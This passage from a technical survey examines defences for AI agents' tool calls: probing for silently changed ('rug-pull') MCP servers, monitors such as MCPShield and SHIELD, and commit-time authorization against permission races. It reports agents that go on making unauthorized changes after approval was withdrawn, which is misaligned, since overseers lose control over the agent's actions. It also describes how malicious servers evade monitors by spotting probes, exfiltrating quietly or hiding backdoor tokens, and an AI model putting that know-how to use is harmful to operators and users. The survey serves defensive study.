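The gate in front of the invoice tool normally has only one candidate, the supplier's current server. If the supplier has changed the code, the gate can no longer reach the original version. Because it can't choose the closest match from several tools, the gate must decide whether this server's answers are close enough to the stored ones.

The gate accepts the server if the average distance is at most the tool's self-distance plus an allowance for sampling error, √(ln(2/δ)/2m). The self-distance is how much the unchanged tool's answers differed when the operator called it twice with the same inputs. The gate is guaranteed to refuse a changed tool with probability 1 − δ only if the change adds more than twice the allowance to the distance.

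| Probes | Allowance at δ = 0.05 | Added distance above which refusal is at least 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 0.51 | No guarantee |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

A dangerous change can stay below these limits. Suppose an invoice has 50 fields of equal weight and the supplier's new code replaces the bank account number on every invoice. The distance is 1/50, or 0.02, so a gate with 512 probes would accept the tool. If the original server were also a candidate, it would be the closest, with a distance of zero.

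Exact equality, a simpler comparison, does better here. It scores an answer as 1 if anything in it differs, so the changed account number gives a distance of 1 and the gate refuses the tool after a few probes. But equality works poorly when answers naturally vary. If one uncleaned timestamp makes every answer different, the self-distance is already 1 and the gate accepts any replacement.

### Corrupted values in completed tasks

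*ProbeID* tested this one-server check on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a public benchmark of tool use, with an agent running Qwen2.5-32B. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In the rug-pull runs, replacement servers had the same names and definitions as the originals but returned some wrong values. The researchers then repeated each of the agent's calls on the original server and compared the answers.

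Without the gate, 93 of 1,476 comparable calls returned corrupted values, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With the gate using up to 512 probes per check, 20 of 1,159 calls returned corrupted values, affecting nine tasks. The gate refused 102 calls in that run and none when the original servers were running. The task counts were the same in all three runs of the experiment. The share of tasks affected fell by 37.5 percentage points, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for that reduction is wide, from 12.5 to 62.5 points.

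The benchmark's success rate was 100% in every condition. It measures whether the agent appears to have completed the task, so an agent that asks for a unit conversion and reports the wrong number it receives still counts as successful. The judge, which was the same model as the agent, gave slightly higher completion scores with the corrupted servers than with the originals. The success rate also stayed at 100% when the gate refused 102 calls, so it can't show whether the protected agents found correct values some other way.

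All 20 remaining corrupted values came from two tools whose responses to every stored probe matched the originals. One computes the determinant of a tensor (a stored array of numbers) that the agent must create first. The probes referred to tensors that didn't exist, so both servers returned the same error. The other tool converts units in batches. Because its input format is nested, the probe generator produced only seven distinct inputs, none of which used a changed conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have exposed either tool.

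For the other tools, the choice of comparison made a large difference to the cost. The table shows one rug-pull run for each setting.

| Comparison | Probes per check, at most | Corrupted calls | Tasks affected | Total probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Share of fields that differ | 32 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 8,398 |
| Share of fields that differ | 128 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 33,891 |
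| Share of fields that differ | 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality | 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

A wrong conversion changed one of several fields, so the distance was 0.13 to 0.18 when measured by the share of fields that differed, but 0.65 to 0.88 when measured by exact equality. Exact equality therefore gave similar protection with one-fifteenth of the probes. The researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results on the same tools, so it needs testing on others.

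The rules for a study of 38 read-only tools were fixed in advance. On 22 local tools with enough distinct inputs, the gate used 512 probes and measured the share of fields that differed. It refused every replacement that changed all answers, but on 14 tools it accepted one that changed about one answer in twenty. It also refused harmless updates, including reworded error messages on all 12 tools where they changed answers and an added response field on five of seven tools. With a stricter allowance, added after these results, the gate caught the rare changes but refused the added field on all seven tools. After each such refusal, the operator has to review the tool and record new reference answers, even if the supplier has only fixed a rounding error.

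### Eleven weeks of real tools

In *ProbeID*, researchers re-tested 59 tools on 16 public servers eleven times over eleven weeks and found that seven had changed although their version numbers hadn't. Three were weather tools whose answers changed with the weather. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon Web Services documentation. The distance between its answers and the original ones rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change.

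The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers' development kit accepted a range of versions of a validation library, so the installer could choose a different one, and the error messages changed. The researchers had not recorded which library version had been installed before. None of the seven changes appears malicious.

When they later applied the gate to the saved answers, using exact equality and up to 32 probes, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had one stored probe each. One probe gives an allowance of 1.36, but the distance can't exceed 1, so the gate would have accepted any answer. The fourth tool's answers had varied so much at the start that its limit was also above 1. A gate should report such cases as untestable instead of accepting them.

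Blocking a weather tool because the weather has changed is a mistake, so the three refusals do not measure how often the gate detects attacks. The invoice tool has a similar problem, because an invoice's status changes when a customer pays it. Its probes would need a test account with invoices that never change.

### Learning from ordinary use

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with monitoring during and after real calls. Before the agent uses a server, a language model writes four sets of test arguments for each tool by default and judges whether the answers fit the tool's description. MCPShield has no stored answers from an approved version to compare against, so a wrong but plausible answer, such as an incorrect temperature, could pass. The test calls also carry a flag marking them as mock calls, which a malicious server might use to recognise them.

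During a real call, MCPShield runs the server in a restricted environment, blocks access outside the permitted files and addresses, and records what the tool does. A language model then reviews the record for suspicious behaviour. After five calls, MCPShield has a baseline. From then on, a model compares recent behaviour with the baseline after every third call. The model scores the drift from 1 to 5 and is told not to treat a change as malicious in itself. The default threshold for rejecting the server is 4.

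The evaluation used 76 malicious servers, including 16 rug pulls. Without a defence, none of the six models stopped any of the rug pulls. The table shows the average results with MCPShield, which uses the same model for its judgments.

| Model | Rug pulls stopped | Stopped before use | Stopped during a call | Stopped by later comparison | Benign servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
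| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 78.5% | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.5% | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 83.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.2% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Monitoring the call itself stopped the most rug pulls for five of the six models. Such monitoring requires the operator to run the server, as in all of Zhou and colleagues' tests. For the supplier-hosted invoice tool, the gate could use only the probes and the returned answers.

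The last column also contradicts the paper's claim that MCPShield avoids false positives. DeepSeek stopped the most rug pulls but rejected almost a fifth of the benign servers, and Qwen rejected more than a quarter. Most of the underlying rates are multiples of 1/17, so each run probably included only about 17 benign servers. Zhou and colleagues don't report a separate rate for harmless updates, which are the harder case for a test of tool changes.

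*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tests SHIELD, a defence that sends no probes. The test servers return correct data for a set number of calls, then begin returning false or incomplete data. SHIELD uses the early calls to learn which fields the tool normally returns, the usual range of its numbers and how many records to expect. It then checks later answers for missing fields, empty results and unusual values. A language model can also compare an answer with an earlier one and with the agent's request.

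Across 360 tasks and six models, SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. These rates count only sessions in which the agent took in a hostile answer. SHIELD worked best when the attack left a visible irregularity. The success rate of attacks that reversed the meaning of an answer, for example by changing "pass" to "fail", fell from 87.9% to 38.3%.

It did much worse when the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, where attacks fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%. In the invoice example, this would be a real invoice belonging to another customer. The fields and amounts would look normal, so only checking who owns the invoice would reveal the problem.

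Attacks that withheld data succeeded almost every time, with or without SHIELD, because blocking an empty answer doesn't recover the missing data. A test of authorization should score these cases differently, since a call that returns nothing has no unauthorized effect.

SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers, a rate that Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If the errors were independent, SHIELD would flag at least one answer in 55% of tasks with ten honest calls. All the tasks mainly retrieve data, so the results don't show how SHIELD would handle a tool that makes payments or changes records.

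The main weakness of this design is that SHIELD learns a new baseline in each session. If the invoice supplier changes its backend overnight, SHIELD will learn to treat the changed answers as normal from the first lookups in the morning. ProbeID avoids this by storing answers at approval, and MCPShield keeps its history between calls. Both still depend on the tool showing its true behaviour while they record it.

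Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes agents trust the false answers that follow. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because it includes no matched runs in which the same server attacks from the first call. The high success rates show that agents accept false data from tools, but agents might accept it just as often without the honest phase.

### What the answers can't show

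If the invoice backend returns the correct invoice but also sends a copy to an outside address, more probes, a longer baseline or a better comparison won't reveal the change, because its answers stay the same. Rostamzadeh and colleagues motivate their work with a real case from 2025, in which the package postmark-mcp went through fifteen clean releases before an update began sending message data to an unauthorized address. But SHIELD reads only a tool's answers, so it would miss such an update if the answers stayed the same.

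MCPShield could record the transfer if the operator ran the package, and operating-system restrictions could block an unfamiliar address. But the destination may look ordinary. For example, an e-mail tool that added a hidden recipient could send the copy through the same mail service it uses for legitimate messages.

The gate also can't use a tool's answers to detect changes that affect only inputs it never tries. *ProbeID* tested a tool that should release a secret only to callers with a valid access token. A replacement that accepted any token was easy to detect because the probes included invalid ones. But a replacement that accepted only the valid tokens and one extra token known only to the attacker would have answered every probe correctly.

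A server might also behave differently when it detects a probe. Secret sampling prevents it from predicting which stored inputs will come next, but hundreds of calls in a short burst don't look like a customer conversation. The *ProbeID* experiments used servers that treated probes and ordinary calls alike. Over many checks, a server could also record the whole set of probes, particularly if the gate sends all of them each time.

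### The cost and side effects of probing

In the agent experiment with the original servers, 269 checks required 135,111 probe calls, about 95 for every call the agent made. Recording the reference answers had already taken another 76,174. That many calls may be acceptable for a local calculator, where a 512-probe check takes less than a second. For a remote weather tool, a 96-probe check took about four minutes because the service was slow and the researchers limited their request rate. Checking less often would require fewer calls but lengthen the change window.

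Probing a tool that writes data can cause harm, since a payment tool would make payments and an e-mail tool would send messages. Even a harmless write can invalidate the comparison. *ProbeID* tested a counter that adds one at each call against a replacement that adds two. When the probes reused the same session, the original's total had increased since the reference run, so its answers no longer matched and the gate abstained in all 30 trials. With a fresh copy of the server for each set of probes, the gate identified the original every time.

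They recommend probing such tools only in a sandbox that the tester can reset, or through a dry-run endpoint that simulates the action. With a fresh sandbox, they also detected a storage tool that had silently stopped overwriting existing values. The operator can create a sandbox for software it runs itself, but the supplier of the invoice tool would have to provide a test system. A dishonest supplier could leave the old code running on the test system and change only the live service.

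## What if conditions change between permission and action?

A tool can behave exactly as it did when the operator approved it and still carry out an unauthorized call, because other conditions can change after the call is sent but before it runs, as in the queued invoice lookup.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the customer's account and proposes a lookup of invoice 4471 |
| 10:01 | The gate finds the permission valid and queues the call for a supervisor |
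| 10:15 | The operator withdraws the agent's access to billing |
| 10:30 | The supervisor approves, and the queue releases the call |
| 10:31 | The billing service returns the invoice |

The gate's decision at 10:01 was correct, but the billing service should not release the invoice at 10:31. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, in which a condition changes after software checks it but before the software acts on the result.

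The agent's observations can also go out of date. Suppose the agent reads that a customer has paid twice and proposes a refund, but a clerk refunds her while the call is waiting. The agent still has permission to issue refunds, but this one would repay her a second time. In the timeline, by contrast, everything the agent read at 10:00 is still true and only the permission has changed. Rereading the account before acting would prevent the second refund, but it wouldn't reveal that the operator had withdrawn access.

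### Acting on an old observation

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench to study outdated observations. They started from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, and kept 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these by hand as vulnerable, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

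They tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor checked for pairs of tools that GPT-4o had identified as risky from their descriptions, but it detected only 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned itself. Fusing two tools into one operation worked better, cutting the average gap between calls in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

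With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to show that the defences help. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of executed runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. They also report no trials in which someone changed the data during the gap, so their figures measure how often a race could occur rather than how often one caused harm.

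Fusing tools saves time because the model no longer interprets the first result before making the second call. The fused tool's code would therefore have to check whether someone had already paid the refund.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the data on a web page changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. The researchers tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In one case, the user asks for a plane ticket costing no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 while the model is still planning. The agent fails if it buys the ticket anyway.

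Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five cases in which the layout changed, such as a pop-up covering a button, because they select a page element directly instead of clicking at a screen position. They still failed the nine cases with changed data or expired codes, where the button was in the expected place but they should no longer have pressed it.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one agent, OpenAI's sample browser application. The monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. If anything relevant has changed just before the agent acts, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed all 14 cases without the monitor, even when the prompt included a warning. With the monitor, it failed none in ten runs of each case.

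A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the monitor's last check and the action. If planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, an attacker who schedules one change at the best moment succeeds with probability

w ÷ (b − a)

provided that w is shorter than b − a. Planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, which gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random time within the range.

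The monitor's perfect score is little evidence that an agent can still do useful work with it. The page changed or expired in every case, so a monitor that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause unnecessary alerts, but they don't measure how often this happens or how many tasks the agent finishes. The monitor also can't detect a change on the shop's server until the page shows it.

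### Acting on an old permission

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes commit-time authorization, a rule for outdated permissions. When a change becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact change. The paper is about lasting effects such as payments and published code, but the rule also fits the invoice lookup if releasing the invoice counts as the effect. A justification has up to five parts.

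| Part | What must be true when the invoice leaves |
|---|---|
| Grant | The agent's access to billing is still in force and covers this lookup |
| Premise | Invoice 4471 still belongs to the customer in the conversation |
| Dependency | The supervisor's review is complete |
| Binding | The service is about to run the same request that the supervisor approved |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the task |

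Commit-time authorization requires all the parts of a justification to hold together. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which becomes version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version. The manager later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3. A gate that checks each part separately would find a live grant from approval 3 and a current version number from approval 4, so it would allow the change. Commit-time authorization refuses it because no live approval covers version 8. This mixing of approvals occurs only in cases constructed for the study, but ordinary mismatches between approval and action have occurred in released products.

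The study collects 17 security advisories for fixed flaws in three such products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In five, an approval still applied after something relevant had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and would carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did, as when a dialog showed a command without its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

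The mechanism, CommitGate, works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an effect and names the justifications that might support it.
2. Trusted software fetches signed statements about each part from the services responsible for them. The agent can't write or alter these statements.
3. CommitGate looks for one complete justification and refuses the call if it finds none.
4. The receiving service checks again and makes the change in a single operation that nothing else can interrupt.

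The last step is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a permission that can be used once, for one exact effect, before it expires. The second service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

A reservation can remain valid after the owner revokes the approval behind it. In one scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the service still accepted the reservation until tick 12. A shorter lifetime narrows this gap but can cause permitted writes to fail. With 16 workers writing to different records on cloud machines, all permitted writes finished when reservations lasted one second, but 3 to 5% failed when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds.

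### Do agents notice that permission has gone?

An agent told to act only while its approval holds might stop on its own when that approval lapses. The same study tested this with 18 tasks whose instructions stated the rule. Partway through, the data's owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs without a gate completed the task by making an unauthorized change. The counts for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs in which the provider refused a request.

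| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Many of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, because the agent's tools couldn't show that an approval was no longer valid. But the agent could have detected 14 of the 36 changes by rereading the data, and four models still completed 8 to 13 of those 14 tasks without authority. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

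Even a reliable notice can arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition occurred because it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. An owner can also withdraw permission after the agent's last check, which the agent can't prevent however careful it is.

Waiting for human approval creates the same problem. LangChain, a library for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it, but version 1.4.4 doesn't read the permission or the data again when the call resumes. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes without authority. In the matching runs with CommitGate's checks added, it carried out none.

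On the 18 service tasks, the protected version also allowed no unauthorized changes. That result was certain in advance because the gate and the scoring code applied the same rule, so the effect on useful work is more informative. The gate refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed. In 42 of the runs with a change, the agent could still finish properly, for example by reading the new version and asking again. GPT-5.6 Sol finished properly in 30 of those 42, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9.

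### Counting versions of a permission

Rereading every part of a justification before each action takes work. A simpler method is to give the permission a version number, stamp each approved call with it, and refuse the call if the permission's number has changed by the time the call is due to run.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an authorization system called ACCA, using a trading agent as the example. ACCA approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority, or "epoch 41", and the order waits in a queue. New evidence about the agent then leads ACCA to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, its epoch doesn't match the current one, so the enforcement point rejects it. The order needs a new approval under epoch 42 before it can run.

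Nobody edited the policy in this example. ACCA calculates what the agent may do from the policy and from evidence that the agent is fit to do it, such as test results. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. A test in calm markets remains an accurate record when prices become volatile, but it no longer supports unsupervised trading if the volatility exceeds what the test covered. Likewise, an evaluation of one model doesn't support giving authority to its replacement.

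The same rule would help an operator decide whether to reuse an earlier safety test of the invoice tool after an update. The test is still valid if the update affects none of the assumptions it relied on. Someone must have recorded those assumptions to apply the rule, and Shajari leaves finding unrecorded ones as an open problem.

The epoch changes only when the agent's authority changes, so it avoids many of the false blocks caused by counters that react to any change. Zheng and colleagues' version-number guard, for example, blocked 80% of harmless changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested nine harmless changes, such as an edit to an unrelated record. A counter covering the whole service refused the agent's write in all nine cases, while checks limited to the facts behind that write allowed all nine. ACCA's epoch can still block acceptable orders. A small order within the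 reduced limit also carries the number 41, so the enforcement point rejects it until the system approves it again.

Shajari tested ACCA with controlled scenarios on one trading prototype connected to a simulated broker. The scenarios tested whether it refuses by default, withdraws and restores authority as evidence changes, applies different policies to the same evidence, ignores changes that should have no effect, and rejects outdated orders. These tests check that the program follows its design in one field, but they don't estimate how often it would stop unauthorized trades in use.

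They also leave out an important case, the withdrawal of permission for a single action. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears one order for $8,000 and then withdraws the clearance. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so the epoch stays at 41 and the comparison succeeds. ACCA's design has a second counter for such changes, but the prototype doesn't implement it. In the invoice example, comparing epochs would detect the operator's withdrawal of all billing access, but not a supervisor's withdrawal of approval for one lookup.

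### Why the check and the write must be one step

A version comparison can also miss a change that happens after it. Suppose a worker compares the epoch numbers at 10:30:00 and finds that both are 41. The epoch changes to 42 a tenth of a second later, and the order reaches the broker a tenth of a second after that. The comparison was correct, but the broker still executes an outdated order. Shajari's prototype makes its comparison at a local gateway before the broker, and the tests don't cover changes after the comparison.

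To close the gap, the service must compare and write in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. A database can do this by locking the permission record until the write is complete, or by accepting an instruction such as "make this change only if the epoch is still 41". The write fails if the epoch changes first, so any write that succeeds was authorized when it happened.

The comparison must also include the right fact. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested both requirements using one service that holds approvals and another that updates tickets. Each table entry had the same outcome in all 15 runs.

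| Case | Ticket version compared during the write | Approval and ticket read again before the write | Reservation used up during the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Permitted write succeeds | Permitted write succeeds | Permitted write succeeds |
| Approval ends before the last check | Unauthorized write | Refused | Refused |
| Approval ends after the last check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused |
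| One approval ends, another still covers the write | Permitted write succeeds | Permitted write succeeds | Permitted write succeeds |

Comparing the ticket's version was atomic but missed the withdrawn approval, because the ticket hadn't changed. Rereading the approval checked the right fact but left time for it to change before the action. The 15 runs provide little more evidence than a single run would, because the model had already written its request and the order of events then determined the result. In this test, the approval always ended before the approval service issued a reservation, so the service refused to issue one.

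CommitGate added little delay, taking up to 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide than a simpler authorizer, out of about 50 milliseconds for the complete path. Contention had a larger effect. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first write had changed the version their permissions were tied to.

### Two permitted calls that break a limit together

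Some permissions expire because another permitted call uses them up. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each check counts only the 9 credits already spent, so both transfers pass and the team spends 11.

The transfers conflict only through the team's total, which the policy reads and each transfer increases. Nobody withdrew a permission or edited a record that either agent had read for its task. An ordinary database check for conflicting writes to the accounts would also find no conflict, because the transfers change different accounts.

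Peng and Wu consider behaviour correct if the result matches what the calls would produce by running one at a time in some order. In that order, the gate must apply the policy to the budget's state before each call, and an allowed call must update that state before the next decision. Whatever the order, 10 credits would already be spent when the gate checked the second transfer, so the gate would deny it. The calls can run concurrently in practice, as long as calls that share a budget can't overlap between check and effect.

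The MasuGate system requires each tool provider to declare which shared quantities its actions read and change. It then locks only those quantities, so teams with separate budgets don't have to wait for each other. In the most demanding test, 256 operations competed under a limit that allowed 50.

| Method | Average number allowed | Most outdated approvals in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act | 79.4 | 30 |
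| Cedar, given the current total with each request | 80.8 | 31 |
| One lock for everything | 50 | 0 |
| Rule written into the database transaction | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate, with locks or reservations | 50 | 0 |

Cedar, a general policy engine, evaluated the rule correctly on the totals it received. The failure came from the way it was connected, which let the total change between the check and the transfer. The table also shows that MasuGate is no safer than a single lock. Its intended advantages are that unrelated calls can run at the same time and operators can change the policy without rewriting the tools.

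Human approval makes it harder to choose between rechecking the budget and reserving credits. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when a 1-credit transfer goes to a supervisor, and another agent spends the last credit during the review. MasuGate can recheck the budget after the review, but then it denies a transfer the supervisor has just approved. Or it can reserve the credit when the review begins, which keeps the approval valid but blocks other work until the supervisor answers. In either case, the guarantee fails if an administrator's script can change the budget directly.

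### Changing conditions at each point

These designs suggest tests for the gate in front of the billing service. The tester withdraws the agent's access, changes the invoice's owner, or uses up what remains of a shared limit, and repeats each change at four points on the timeline.

| When the change happens | Correct result | Fault the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent reads, before the gate checks | Refusal | The gate relies on facts that the agent supplied |
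| While the call waits for the supervisor | Refusal | Nothing checks again when the queue releases the call |
| After the last check, before the effect | Refusal | The check and the effect are separate steps |
| After the effect | The effect stands | The scoring code applies a permission from the wrong time |

A change made at a random time will rarely fall between the last check and the action. At the rate Jiang and colleagues measured, a tester would need several hundred trials to expect one success. A more reliable test pauses the gate after its last check, makes the change, and lets the call continue, as *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* does. To test the shared limit, the tester can hold two calls at that point and release them together, and exactly one should succeed.

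Each test needs matched controls, in which something changes but the call should still succeed. Otherwise, a gate that refuses every delayed call would pass. For example, the tester could edit another customer's invoice, or withdraw one of two approvals, each of which covers the lookup.

Tests should check outcomes at the receiving service, comparing each effect with the permission in force at that moment. Checking only the final data can miss the failure completely. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Without a gate, 13 of 15 runs made unauthorized changes, and the benchmark's scoring code counted all 13 as successes.

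## How can results be compared across agent frameworks?

A gate that works in one framework may fail in another, even with the same rules, because frameworks represent calls differently, expose different information before a call runs, and offer different places to stop it. Gates tested in different frameworks therefore can't be ranked by their published rates.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes data outside the company. In one system this is a shell command, in another a tool call, and in a third a state change in a vendor-hosted session. A rule that recognises only one of these forms would miss the other two.

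### Translating calls into a common record

One solution is to write an adapter for each framework. The adapter translates a proposed call into a common action record, passes the record to the gate and applies the gate's answer. For the invoice tool, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool and server | `invoice_lookup` on the billing supplier's server |
| Definition | Hash of the definition that the client now holds |
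| Arguments | `invoice_id: 4471` and any others |
| Task and user | The support conversation and the customer in it |
| Permission | Current version of the agent's access to billing |
| Control | Whether the adapter holds the call until the gate answers |

The tool call contains only the tool's name and arguments. The adapter has to get the other information it needs elsewhere, and a framework may not make all of it available.

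The last field matters because an adapter may receive a call without being able to stop it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, which has adapters for LangGraph, MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate work to each other. The adapters mark each event as either a held operation or an observation. The LangGraph adapter can hold tool calls that pass through its wrapper, but it can only observe the individual steps of the agent's workflow. An MCP adapter can do either, depending on how the operator configures it. The same rule can therefore block an action at one point and only report it at another.

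The gates' outputs need to be translated into common terms too. Ferrando combines two monitors: one returns "violation" and the other returns "unsafe destination". AgenticRV converts both to "reject" before selecting an action. A tester can then swap one monitor for another without changing the adapters.

AEGIS has the widest coverage, with 14 integrations: nine for Python, four for JavaScript and TypeScript, and one for Go. It patches the libraries that agents use to call models. When a model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS sends the tool's name and arguments to one central gateway. Some of the 14, such as those for Anthropic and OpenAI, connect to a model provider instead of an agent framework. The record also lacks detail, since a name and arguments alone wouldn't show that a router is about to send a call to an older version of GitHub's server.

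Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set they assembled and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. These figures are for the gateway as a whole, so they don't show whether the 14 integrations behave alike.

### A small comparison grid

When a gate fails in one framework, the fault may lie in the gate's policy or in the adapter. To tell which, the tester can write a correct action record by hand for each scenario and give it directly to the gate. A scripted caller then makes the same call in each framework, with and without the gate.

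The grid below uses invented results for three frameworks. The gate blocks any call that uses a field missing from the approved schema, and any call the agent no longer has permission to make.

| Change | Arm | Handwritten record | Framework A | Framework B | Framework C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `copy_to` added (should be blocked) | No gate | – | Copy sent | Copy sent | Copy sent |
| | Gate | Block | Block, no copy | Allow, copy sent | Block, no copy |
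| `language` added (should run) | No gate | – | Lookup runs | Lookup runs | Lookup runs |
| | Gate | Block | Block, no lookup | Allow, lookup runs | Block, no lookup |
| Access withdrawn while the call waits (should be refused) | No gate | – | Invoice returned | Invoice returned | Invoice returned |
| | Gate | Block | Block, no invoice | Block, no invoice | No decision, invoice returned |

The gate blocks the harmless `language` field even when it receives a correct record. This is a policy error, and the gate's developer has to fix it.

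The `copy_to` result in framework B is an adapter error, because the gate decides correctly on the handwritten record but incorrectly on the adapter's. Comparing the two records would show that B's adapter copies only the fields in the approved schema. The gate therefore never receives the address, but the framework still sends it as part of the original call.

The `language` lookup runs in framework B because the adapter also drops that field, which cancels out the gate's error. A and B both get two out of three results right, even though B sends invoices to strangers.

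Framework C has an uncovered path. Its queue releases waiting calls without passing them through the adapter, so the gate makes no decision about them.

In another kind of failure, which would appear as "Block, copy sent", the gate decides correctly but the adapter doesn't apply the decision. An adapter for Gupta's ToolContractGate would fail this way if it checked only whether the web request had succeeded and didn't read the decision in the response.

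The grid includes rows without a gate because a framework might on its own stop the dangerous call, for example by keeping the old schema and removing `copy_to`.

### What frameworks do without an added gate

Two audits examined what frameworks check by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) covers specific versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to payment functions. It examines whether anything checks the values in a proposed call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

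LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks whether a particular call and its arguments are authorized before running it. In LangChain, a callback can record a call but can't stop it by returning a value, and developers who want human approval have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and relies on the limits of the operator's API key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or price the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have checks of its own.

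He confirmed the LangChain finding in a running test. He built a mock payment system with a tool that changes the account receiving a merchant's payouts, and wrote a fixed call that names an attacker's account. LangChain's normal dispatch executed the call. When he passed the same call through his own gate, ScopeGate, it blocked the call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. A companion demonstration gave the same result for LlamaIndex, but the finding on Stripe's toolkit comes from reading its code.

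ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that was told the reasons for each refusal. It allowed all ten harmless calls. In all these tests, the gate ran inside the application. Mellafe Zuvic argues that it would protect equally well as a separate proxy or a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects passes through it. A comparison grid would test that condition for each framework.

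Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP. Both work for VotalAI, which sells an authorization product. They considered four threats:

- hostile text leads an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds
- an attacker steals an access token and uses it elsewhere
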